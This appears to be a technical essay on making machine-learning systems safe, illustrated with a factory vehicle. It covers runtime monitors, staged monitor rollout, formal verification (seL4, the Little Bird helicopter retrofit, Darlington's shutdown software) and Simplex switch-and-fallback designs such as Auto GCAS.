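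A statistical tool called SYSAI finds the thresholds. It starts a simulated run from a chosen position and heading, records how far the aircraft strays, and fits a model that predicts the result for starting points it hasn't tried. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI picks the next starting point where the result would improve the model most, giving priority to points near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This produces a map of the starting points from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline. R2U2 stores the safe region as a simple shape, such as an ellipse, and checks whether the actual starting point lies inside it.

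The analysis also led to a rule that limits operation to between 9:00 and 14:30, which requires only a clock to check. The training images were all taken at 9:00, and the tracker's success rate dropped after 14:00, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway in the images.

The rule about the runway's edge uses the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, so if the network wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the runway, the rule raises no alarm as the aircraft rolls off the side. He and Schumann add signals from the navigation system to improve the monitoring, though they don't treat these signals as verified either. They worked entirely in a simulator and give no figures for how many failures the rules caught. Besides reporting problems, their design can switch to a second network or a trusted fallback.

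### Statistical distances and trained monitors

*SafeML* (2020) describes a monitor that compares the data in use with the training data and requires no rule about the system's behaviour. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a quantity such as image brightness, let *F*(*x*) be the share of training images with a brightness of at most *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share for recent images. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

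*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Suppose 20% of the detector's training images had a brightness of 80 or less, but 65% of the last 200 images have. The distance between the two brightness distributions is then at least 0.45. If it exceeds a chosen limit, the system notifies a person or uses another method.

The monitor has to collect a buffer of images first, because a small sample can differ from the training set by chance. Even if nothing has changed, the distance between 200 independent images and a large training set exceeds about 0.1 one time in twenty. With 20 images, it exceeds about 0.3 equally often. The vehicle takes 20 seconds to collect 200 images, but successive images aren't independent, so the monitor would need more time than that. The method can therefore detect failing lamps or a change of season, but not a worker who steps out between two racks.

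*SafeML* also uses the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy, with mixed results. On one artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave estimates of about 93% for four classifiers whose true average accuracy was around 99%. A fifth classifier was right only 59% of the time, but the same distance gave an estimate of 77%, and another distance gave 99%. The estimates were furthest off for the least accurate classifier, where an alarm matters most, so an organisation should treat a large distance as a sign that the data has changed and measure accuracy some other way.

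Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, address the effect on accuracy directly by training a second network to recognise conditions in which the first performs badly. Their example is a classifier for road signs, and they build the monitor as follows:

1. Take clear images and add haze and blur at several strengths. For haze, each pixel value *x* becomes (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but haze).
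2. Make a separate copy of the dataset for every combination. Two effects at five strengths each give 25 copies.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy.
4. Label every image in a copy according to that accuracy: "normal operation" above 70%, "reduced speed" between 40% and 70%, and "stop" below 40%.
5. Train the monitor to predict the label from a single image.

In operation, the monitor needs neither the right answer nor, unlike the uncertainty wrapper, separate readings of the weather.

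The labels describe conditions and don't show whether an individual answer is correct. In a copy with 75% accuracy, every image is labelled "normal operation" even though a quarter of the answers are wrong. The thresholds are only an illustration, and a person detector would need far stricter ones from the hazard analysis. The monitor may also miss a kind of degradation that nobody simulated, and because it is itself a trained network, it may fail on the same images as the classifier. Kaakai and Raffi list independence from the model's causes of failure among the design principles that large industrial companies have agreed on. A plain brightness check is crude, but it has an advantage by that standard because an engineer can review all of its code in a few minutes.

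### Monitoring in practice

Few published monitors come with evidence from real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) examined 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45, mostly vendors' websites, offered no formal evaluation.

One difficulty is that ground truth, the correct answer for each case, often arrives late or never. For example, nobody records whether an aisle was clear when the detector reported it as clear. Nearly half the studies in the 2025 review use methods that need no correct answers, such as comparing current data with past data, but somebody still has to show that the results of these methods correspond to actual errors. The braking rule is easier to check because the speed sensor provides the correct answer.

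Logs are often missing too. Nearly half the studies in that review don't mention any way to record what the monitor observed. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier interview study in which the most prominent problem with models in production was the lack of runtime measurements, logs and user feedback. After three years of operation, the vehicle's manufacturer might find that it has no record of the speeds after each stop command.

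Each alarm also needs a team responsible for it. In the 2026 review, 30 of 94 sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and 31 report difficulty in tracing a fault to the component that caused it. These problems make each other worse. A late stop could come from water on the floor, worn brake pads, a faulty speed sensor or a changed setting on the fleet server. Four different teams may look after these, and each can reasonably assume that another team should handle the alarm.

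The 2025 survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues recorded complaints about extra work, too many alerts and thresholds that are hard to set. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey platform, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so makers of safety-critical machinery may have different experiences. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the same paper, found that most models in production had no monitoring.

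### From old logs to automatic intervention

The manufacturer can discover most of these problems before the monitor affects the vehicle. It could introduce the braking rule in five stages.

The engineers first replay old logs through the monitor, as Amazon's tool PObserve does with the logs of ordinary software. They count the alarms per thousand stops and check whether the rule flags the days when maintenance staff found worn brakes. Only the developers need to look at these alarms. Suppose the rule flags 2,000 of 100,000 recorded stops, mostly because a speed sensor reads 0.05 metres per second when the vehicle is standing still. The engineers then treat any speed below 0.1 metres per second as zero. They test the revised rule on logs they haven't used yet, and move to the next step if it flags the known brake faults and few healthy stops.

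In shadow mode, the monitor runs on live data, but its output goes only to a file. Naveed and colleagues' 2025 review includes a paper by Guissouma, Zink and Sax that applies shadow mode to updated models. Running a monitor in this mode reveals lost or delayed messages and extra computing load, which a replay can't. A named engineer reviews the alarms the next morning. A technician measures the actual stopping distance for a sample of stops, including some without an alarm, because missed faults would otherwise stay hidden. The trial has to last long enough to cover the evening floor wash and the busiest shifts. Before anyone else receives the alarms, the results must show that the vehicle reacts as fast as before and that the alarms agree with the measurements. By the 3/*n* bound, 1,000 healthy stops without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate below 0.3%. At 200 stops a day, that could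 still mean a false alarm every other day.

In the next, advisory stage, the alarm goes to the shift supervisor while the vehicle keeps working. The supervisor needs a written instruction, for example to take the vehicle out of service after its current job and have its brakes tested. The manufacturer now measures how quickly people respond and how many alarms lead to a repair or another useful action. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* warns that repeated alerts with little guidance can lead teams to ignore or disable a monitor. If responses become slower or rarer, the monitor should go back to shadow mode until the engineers find out why. It can move past the advisory stage once supervisors answer practically every alarm in time and the brake tests confirm most of them.

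The monitor can then hold an action until a person approves it. After a late stop, the fleet server assigns the vehicle no new job until a technician releases it. This works because the vehicle is parked and can wait. The same arrangement would suit Renault's plant, where an alarm about a dark image could send the weld to the operator who already inspects welds on a screen. The manufacturer should track the number of holds, the time lost, and how often a released vehicle stops late again. If technicians release every vehicle within seconds, they probably aren't testing the brakes. Before going further, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle stays parked when nobody answers, and that technicians' findings justify most of the holds.

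A monitor that intervenes automatically could reduce the vehicle's top speed from 2 to 1.6 metres per second after a late stop. The vehicle would then stop within 1 second and 0.8 metres, even on the wet floor. A technician looks for the cause afterwards and restores the old limit. The manufacturer counts unnecessary slowdowns and late stops that the monitor missed, and measures the delay before the new limit takes effect. It also needs a rule against rapid switching between the two limits, similar to the one He and Schumann use to keep their system from switching back and forth between components.

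The manufacturer must meet most of the requirements for this last stage before switching it on. The monitor is now a critical part and needs the evidence required of one. The hazard analysis has to cover the dangers of intervening, such as a sudden slowdown in front of another vehicle. The safety case must also show that slowing down or stopping is safe whenever the monitor can trigger it, and some designs use formal proof for this. A new version of the monitor has to start again with the old logs.

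## Starting with proof of the most critical part

A monitor can report a late stop only after the brakes have begun to fail, and an uncertainty estimate has a permitted error rate. Engineers who prefer to start with proof argue that some failures are too serious to leave to either. A proof covers every behaviour of a part within its stated assumptions, including coincidences that may never appear in three years of logs. If engineers choose the part well, it can also keep faults in other parts from spreading, so most of the software can stay unproved. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, mentions that proof helps with the unproved software too, because it makes the assumptions about hardware and configuration explicit, so testers know where to concentrate.

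### Model checking, deductive verification and interactive proof

Model checking requires the least training. Engineers describe a part as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another, and write the property as a rule. A program called a model checker works out every state the part can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the checker prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads to that state.

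Suppose the factory vehicle's braking controller can be driving, braking or parked. The detector sends it stop commands, and the fleet server sends messages to resume. The vehicle must never drive while a stop command is active. The checker might find that a stop command and a resume message can arrive in the same processing cycle, and that the controller handles the resume message last and drives on. Testers could easily miss this, because the two messages must arrive within milliseconds of each other. The engineers change the logic to ignore resume messages while a stop command is active, and run the checker again.

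Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so 40 variables allow over a trillion combinations. Checkers such as NuSMV describe large sets of states with a formula instead of listing them. This works well for logic that uses yes-or-no values and short lists of options. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins could use such a checker after a couple of days' training, with some continued mentoring. Calculations with decimal numbers are much harder to check. For one aircraft component, the company had to convert decimal numbers to whole numbers, which lost precision, so the checks could reveal errors but no longer guarantee their absence.

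Deductive verification works on the program code. An engineer writes a contract for each function, which sets out what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. A tool turns the code and the contract into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them. Take a function that caps the vehicle's speed. If the requested speed *v* is above 2 metres per second, it returns 2, and otherwise it returns *v*. The contract requires the result to be at most 2 and at most *v*. The tool produces one formula for each path through the code:

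*v* > 2 → (2 ≤ 2 and 2 ≤ *v*)

*v* ≤ 2 → (*v* ≤ 2 and *v* ≤ *v*)

Both hold for every *v*, so the function fulfils its contract for every possible request. Real code is harder to prove when it contains loops, because the engineer usually has to supply an invariant for each loop, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Airbus found the effort worthwhile for safety-critical flight software. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced traditional unit tests, which try out individual functions, with what it calls "unit proof", starting with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350.

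In interactive proof, a specialist develops the argument step by step, and a program called a theorem prover checks each step. This takes the most skill, but it can establish properties that are beyond automatic tools. Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International used it in 1993 and 1994 on the AAMP5, a processor for aircraft. For each instruction, they set out to prove that

abs(*i*ₙ(… *i*₁(*m*))) = *I*(abs(*m*))

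Here *m* is the chip's detailed internal state, *I* is the instruction as a programmer sees it, *i*₁ to *i*ₙ are the small internal steps that carry it out, and abs removes the internal detail. Running the steps and then removing the detail must give the same result as removing the detail first and then applying the instruction.

To test the method, the project planted two subtle errors in the material that SRI received, and the proofs exposed both. The team had already found two real errors while writing the specification. The project took 308 hours per verified instruction, which fell to about 38 on a simpler processor designed with proof in mind.

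The three methods can complement each other. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a system that translates one Java program into input for three tools. Dafny checks the contracts of individual steps, FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole state machine, and the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL proves that the program can't get stuck.

### Rockwell Collins's window manager

The window manager in Rockwell Collins's ADGS-2100 system decides which information appears on which cockpit display. If a component fails, the window manager picks the most critical information and routes it from a working source to the most suitable panel. An error in this logic could leave the crew without flight data they need.

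The engineers designed the window manager in Simulink, a graphical tool, and generated its code from the same diagrams. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a translator from Simulink to NuSMV, so nobody had to write and maintain a separate model for the proof. The design had 16,117 basic blocks in five components, which the team could analyse separately. The component with the most reachable states had 1.5 × 10³⁷ of them. Testing them all at a billion states per second would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

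The team checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the window manager's own developers were writing properties and repeating the checks after every design change. Miller attributes this to the translator, which by then ran in minutes without manual work.

Miller doesn't estimate how many of the 98 errors ordinary tests would have caught, but another of his projects compared model checking with testing. One team used model checking on part of the flight software for an unmanned Lockheed Martin aircraft, while a separate team tested it against the same requirements. The model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testers found none despite spending almost 50% more time. However, Lockheed Martin rated none of the 12 as a threat to flight safety, and three came from requirements that the software didn't implement yet. Miller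 also acknowledges that the testing was not comprehensive.

The window manager was still in development, so finding errors early saved the team expensive rework. The manufacturer of the factory vehicle has already paid for most such rework. It may also have few design models to translate, like the engineers at BAE Systems.

### How seL4 separates programs

An operating-system kernel controls access to a computer's processor, memory and devices, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the machine. A microkernel performs only a minimum of these functions and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C code.

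To use an object, such as a message channel or a block of memory, a program on seL4 must hold a capability for it. A capability combines a reference to the object with a set of rights, for example the right to send messages but not receive them. Engineers write an access policy that specifies what rights each program has over the others.

The central proof about seL4, checked in Isabelle/HOL, is that the C code never behaves in a way that its specification doesn't predict. Klein and colleagues describe three further results that build on it:

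- **Authority confinement:** no program ever gains more rights than the access policy allows.
- **Integrity:** no program can change data unless the policy permits it.
- **Confidentiality:** no program can learn another's data without permission, although the proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

Suppose the vehicle's braking controller shares a computer with the program that communicates with the fleet server, and the policy allows this program only to send speed requests to the controller. An attacker who takes over the communication program can request any speed but can't change the controller's code or its stored speed limit. The attack can directly affect only the buffer that receives the controller's messages and the state of the process that reads them. The controller must still reject a request for 3 metres per second, so the small speed-cap function is worth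 proving too.

The proofs hold only for particular processors. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the full chain of proofs from the access policy down to the machine code covered only ARMv7, a 32-bit design. According to talks in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the security proofs now extend to 64-bit Arm processors, but the proof of protection against timing leaks is still in progress.

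### Retrofitting the Unmanned Little Bird

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried out seL4 on existing vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests. It has two main computers. The flight computer controls the aircraft, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

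In 2013, DARPA hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to test the original helicopter. Boeing had designed it for safety, with little thought of attackers. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory faults that involved third-party components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

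Klein and colleagues compare the retrofit to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. In slightly simplified form, the engineers changed the mission computer as follows:

1. They put all the existing software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine imitates a computer, so Linux and the old programs ran inside it as before. This step brought no security by itself, because an attacker who got in through the camera software was still in the same virtual machine as everything else.
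2. They divided the software between two virtual machines, one for the mission manager and the ground-station link and one for the camera, and gave the shared network connection a component of its own. Only narrow channels connected the three.
3. They rewrote the mission manager, communications and encryption to run directly on seL4, without Linux. They used Ivory, a language that prevents the memory errors common in C. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine, because rewriting it would have taken more effort than it was worth.
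4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each component. From the network component, an attacker could alter messages but not forge a command, because the messages were encrypted. From the camera's virtual machine, an attacker could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check the data it received.

The helicopter could fly after each phase of the programme, so Boeing never had to replace the whole system at once. In the last phase, the engineers also rewrote parts of the flight computer's software in Ivory.

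The programme checked the design as well as the code. A tool called AGREE takes a contract for each component and tries to prove that the contracts together guarantee a property of the whole system. The team used it to verify the rules under which a ground station may control the helicopter. For example, a station cleared only for the camera can't set a new course. AGREE assumes that each component meets its contract, so engineers have to support that assumption with other evidence, such as tests.

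Boeing's own engineers, including staff from its defence business and its research division, did the re-engineering with some support from the researchers who had built the tools. They did not need to be specialists in proof because the most difficult proof, that of seL4, already existed. The vehicle's manufacturer could likewise adopt a verified kernel, and its specialist could spend the year dividing up the software and proving the small parts specific to the vehicle.

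The red team attacked the new software after each phase, with access to the design documents, source code and analysis results. It attacked first by remote link and later also from the less critical components on board. It found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which called the vehicles resilient against most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

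In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack. An infected device in its USB socket released a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. Malicious camera software, which simulated sabotage by a supplier, tried to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace. The red team also had full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

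### The unproved parts of the helicopter

Ivory rules out memory errors, but nobody proved that the software would fly the helicopter correctly. The flight computer used VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because the computer had no direct contact with the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

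The proofs around seL4 also had gaps. The theorems about automatically generated communication code covered only one of several types of connection. The proof that the system starts with the correct access rights applied to a precise model of the start-up program, not to its code. The argument that isolation keeps unauthorised commands from the flight computer was informal. It assumed that the encryption was sound and excluded attacks that jam the radio. The team also treated every command from an authorised operator as legitimate, including a command to crash.

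The attacks don't show how much the proof contributed. The engineers also divided the software, wrote new authentication components and replaced code in an unsafe language, and these changes alone might have stopped the attacks that worked in 2013. Even an unproved kernel might have contained the attack from the camera. The proof gives the most protection against attacks the red team didn't think of, and no exercise can measure that. Both published accounts come from people who worked on the programme.

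Isolation also does little to protect against the vehicle's most likely failure, in which the detector reports that an aisle is clear when a worker is in it, because the false report reaches the controller through a permitted channel.

### The shutdown computers at Darlington

The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario is an example of proof limited to a protective function. The Canadian nuclear industry must keep safety systems separate from those that run the plant. Darlington's two independent shutdown systems use different shutdown technologies and types of computer so that one fault is less likely to disable both. In each system, trip computers determine from sensor readings whether to shut the reactor down. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) gives the size of the first system's redesigned trip-computer software as about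 40,000 lines, including comments, with 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Wassyng and Lawford were both consultants to the station's operator, Ontario Hydro.

Ontario Hydro had written the original software in the late 1980s, and the regulators didn't know how to judge whether it was reliable. David Parnas, a computer scientist who advised them, suggested writing a new description of what the software should do, without looking at the code. The project then verified the code against this description and took the regulators through the results. In 1990, the regulators concluded that the software was safe to use but that Ontario Hydro should redesign it to make it easier to maintain. Verifying the code after it was finished got it accepted but didn't avoid a redesign, and Wassyng and Lawford call the process "successful but painful".

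For the redesign, the engineers wrote the requirements as tables of conditions and results. No two conditions in a table may be true at once, and at least one must always be true:

*c*ᵢ ∧ *c*ⱼ = false for *i* ≠ *j*, and *c*₁ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ = true

This catches mistakes that are easy to overlook in ordinary text. Suppose the vehicle's speed limit is 1.6 metres per second after a late stop, 1 metre per second when the detector is undecided, and 2 metres per second otherwise. These rules seem complete, but they give two different limits when the detector is undecided after a late stop. A correct table needs a separate row for that case:

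| Late stop recorded? | Detector undecided? | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0 |
| Yes | No | 1.6 |
| No | Yes | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 |

The nuclear engineers accepted the tables largely because the conditions were written as ordinary phrases, such as "setpoint is requested", each defined exactly elsewhere. Any specification needs to be readable by engineers in the field, because a proof specialist seldom knows enough about reactors or brakes to notice a wrong requirement.

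### Collins's INSPECTA project

Rockwell Collins is now part of Collins Aerospace, which leads a DARPA project called INSPECTA. INSPECTA aims to make such retrofits possible for defence engineers who aren't experts in formal methods. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer describes a plan similar to the helicopter's retrofit. The team will run old code in virtual machines, move selected critical components to the memory-safe language Rust and prove their most important properties.

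By September 2025, the team had completed the equivalent of the helicopter's first step. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that RapidEdge, Collins's mission software for groups of drones, ran unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. The test used a real processor board in an otherwise simulated aircraft. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. However, seL4's multicore support was still in development, so two RapidEdge applications that didn't fit on one core ran elsewhere in the simulation.

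Cofer lists better security as one of the benefits, because the virtual machine has only one interface to the outside. Klein and colleagues are less optimistic and think a single virtual machine adds no security. A single interface makes the virtual machine harder to break into, but an attacker who succeeds can still reach every application inside.

The project was still extending its tools in May 2026, when Tahat, Hardin and colleagues published *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*. The paper presents an AI assistant that turns written requirements into contracts and repairs code until it passes verification. It demonstrates the assistant on a standard example, the controls of an infant incubator, and lists Rust components on seL4 as future work.

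In September, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University told the seL4 summit that the project was applying its HAMR tools to RapidEdge. HAMR generates code from a model of the system. It can now also generate runtime monitors from the contracts and check timed rules with R2U2, the monitor from NASA's runway experiment. A manufacturer that has written contracts for a proof could therefore use them to monitor components it hasn't proved. None of these accounts reports a finished proof of a RapidEdge component.

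### Choosing a part to verify

A good candidate for proof is small, although lines of code are a poor measure of size. The window manager's design was large but easy to check because it used only yes-or-no values and short lists of options. Miller found portions like this in every system he examined, and these often gave developers the most trouble. Small design changes can create more of them. For example, a separate function could compare the vehicle's speed with the limit and pass only "too fast" or "not too fast" to the braking logic.

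The part also needs a stable interface, because a change at its boundary can invalidate the contracts on both sides. The implementation can change more often if the tools repeat the proof automatically and the properties don't depend on internal details. Old code with an established interface can be a reasonable candidate. According to the seL4 Foundation, the software company Galois verified an existing network driver written in C because the project had too little time and money for a new one. The team had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from a datasheet, and it replaced calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications, so the result depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction and the stand-ins.

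Engineers must also be able to state the property precisely, and the consequences of failure must justify the work. Miller considers the proof for the AAMP7G processor, which keeps data of different secrecy levels apart, probably the most expensive in his collection. He also ranks it among the most important, because several later products relied on it. For the factory vehicle, the candidates compare as follows:

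| Part | Small? | Stable interface? | Property that engineers can state | Serious consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking logic | Yes | Yes | Never drives while a stop command is active | Yes |
| Speed cap | Yes, a few lines | Yes | Never allows more than 2 metres per second | Yes |
| Person detector | No | Yes | None that covers every image of a person | Yes |
| Route planner | No | No, it changes with the factory layout | Never chooses the ramp | Only if it uses the ramp |

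The specialist could begin by running a model checker on the braking logic, then write contracts for the speed cap and the function that calculates the braking force. The specialist doesn't need to prove the route planner correct, because its one important property is that routes avoid the ramp, and a short function can reject any finished route that includes it. This approach doesn't work for the detector, because a function that checked its answers would itself have to recognise people.

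## Proving only the switch and the fallback

A short function can check whether the factory vehicle still has room to stop, even though it can't check whether the person detector is right. Engineers who prefer to prove only the switch and the fallback rely on this.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to engineers who wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade control software while the system kept running. It has three parts:

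- **The main controller** does the normal work. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- **The fallback** is a controller simple enough for engineers to verify.
- **The decision module**, or switch, determines at every step which of the two controls the machine.

The general name for such designs is runtime assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 covers them for aircraft.

The switch has to do more than check that the system is safe now, because a vehicle one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet. Call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onwards, and let *R* be the set of all recoverable states. The system stays safe if three conditions hold:

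1. It starts in *R*.
2. The switch admits an action of the main controller only if the system will still be in *R* afterwards.
3. From any state in *R*, the fallback keeps the system in *R*.

The proof holds for any main controller, because it doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions. The manufacturer could retrain the detector every month without repeating the proof. With a worse detector, the vehicle would lose time because the fallback would take over more often, but it wouldn't be less safe.

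### The stopping distance of the factory vehicle

The switch needs a sensor that doesn't depend on the detector. Suppose the manufacturer adds a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path. The scanner can't recognise people, but for an object that stands still it doesn't have to. The fallback is a controlled stop. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the vehicle needs a distance of

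*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

To allow for wet floors and worn pads, the manufacturer bases the proof on a deceleration of 1 metre per second every second, half of what the brakes achieve on a dry floor. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, *d* is 1 + 2 = 3 metres.

If the switch decides ten times per second, the vehicle travels 0.2 metres between decisions. With a pallet 3.1 metres ahead, the vehicle can still stop, but a tenth of a second later only 2.9 metres would be left, which is too short to stop in. The switch must therefore trigger the stop now. It can allow another step at full speed only if the pallet is at least 3.2 metres away.

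The specialist would have to prove that the code computes this distance correctly, that the main controller can't cancel a stop, and that the fallback applies the brakes. No proof can show that the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration, but the runtime monitor for late stops can check that in operation.

Measurement errors widen the margin. If the scanner can overestimate a distance by half a metre, the switch has to act half a metre earlier. A speed reading that is 0.1 metres per second too low adds another 26 centimetres. In aisles where the scanner can see only 3 metres ahead, for example because of frequent corners, the vehicle has to drive more slowly instead. The table leaves out the extra 0.2 metres between decisions:

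| Largest scanner error | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Top speed with 3 m of view | Time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m | 2.00 m/s | 50 s |
| 0.5 m | 3.5 m | 1.79 m/s | 56 s |
| 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.56 m/s | 64 s |

The margin must be much larger to allow for moving people. The stop takes 2.5 seconds, in which a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres, so the switch would have to act at 7 metres. Because the scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, it would have to treat every pallet as a walking person. With 3 metres of view, the top speed would be 0.87 metres per second, and every trip would take more than twice as long.

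### The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses a switch and a fallback on fighter aircraft, where the main controller is the pilot. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain, and starts a recovery at the last instant. This recovery is the fallback, and it pulls the aircraft up. Because the system acts so late, pilots can still fly low on purpose.

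Auto GCAS was also retrofitted. The Air Force began adding it to existing F-16s in September 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, and by 2016 more than 600 had it. The aircraft needed a compatible digital computer, but the system is a software update. According to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019), it reached the F-35A seven years earlier than planned. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it too.

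The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Air Combat Command reports that in earlier tests, the system pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* bound, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2% per recovery, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. An earlier study had estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

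All these figures come from organisations that developed, sell or fly the system, and none of them measures how often it took over unnecessarily. Because they come from flight tests and operation, they are better evidence for the switch-and-fallback design than for formal proof. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog, which breaks the second condition for safety. An override is reasonable when the main controller is a trained pilot who may know something the terrain map doesn't show, but a manufacturer should hardly let a neural network override the system.

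### A balancing pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the Simplex architecture into two machines controlled by neural networks. In each, the network runs in one virtual machine, while the switch, the fallback and the connection to the motors are in another on the same chip. The network therefore can't operate the motors directly, even if it crashes or an attacker takes it over.

One machine is a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. Its fallback is a classical controller that can keep it balanced. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state: the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. Nesti and colleagues combine these into a vector **x** and calculate an instability index

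**x**ᵀ*P***x**

where the matrix *P* gives the recoverable region the shape of an ellipsoid. Below 1, the fallback should be able to recover. The switch activates the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it has dropped below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the fallback took over and brought it back into balance.

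However, the switch checks the current state instead of the state after the network's next command, so one bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the switch reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't predict the next state because their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region and because the computer had little time to spare. Even without the prediction, the network's slowest response took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The pendulum never left the recoverable region this way in their experiments, but a test result doesn't give the guarantee that makes the architecture attractive.

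The other machine is a small rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor. As it approaches an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. A person must confirm the stop before the network may drive again. A cardboard box that the researchers threw in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers reduced the side margins to avoid many unnecessary stops. They justified this partly by the fact that the network can't request more than 1 metre per second. But this makes the rover's safety depend on a property of the network, the component that the architecture is designed not to rely on. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed requests. The rover swerved more and the fallback limited its speed several times, but it reached the end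 of the corridor without a collision. The result is encouraging, although the attack meant that the 1 metre per second limit no longer helped justify the small margins.

### Learned information in the switch

A switch that uses little information has to be conservative. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, May 2026) notes that safety standards forbid a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs, and works out when the layer could use them without losing its guarantee.

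The starting point is an earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, which guards a learned obstacle detector. Its safety layer uses a classical algorithm on laser data. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings, so more distant obstacles must be taller. This guarantee and the car's stopping distance together give a top speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also brakes for cars parked in the next lane.

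Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the lane boundaries that a learned component has found. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, merely releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Whether it may use a learned output depends on how that output relates to the component it guards:

- **Independent outputs are allowed.** Lane detection qualifies if it doesn't use the results of obstacle detection and obstacle detection doesn't use its results.
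- **Outputs that feed the guarded component are forbidden.** If a learned filter cleans up the images for the obstacle detector, one badly filtered image could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.
- **Outputs that depend on the guarded component are also excluded.** They would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

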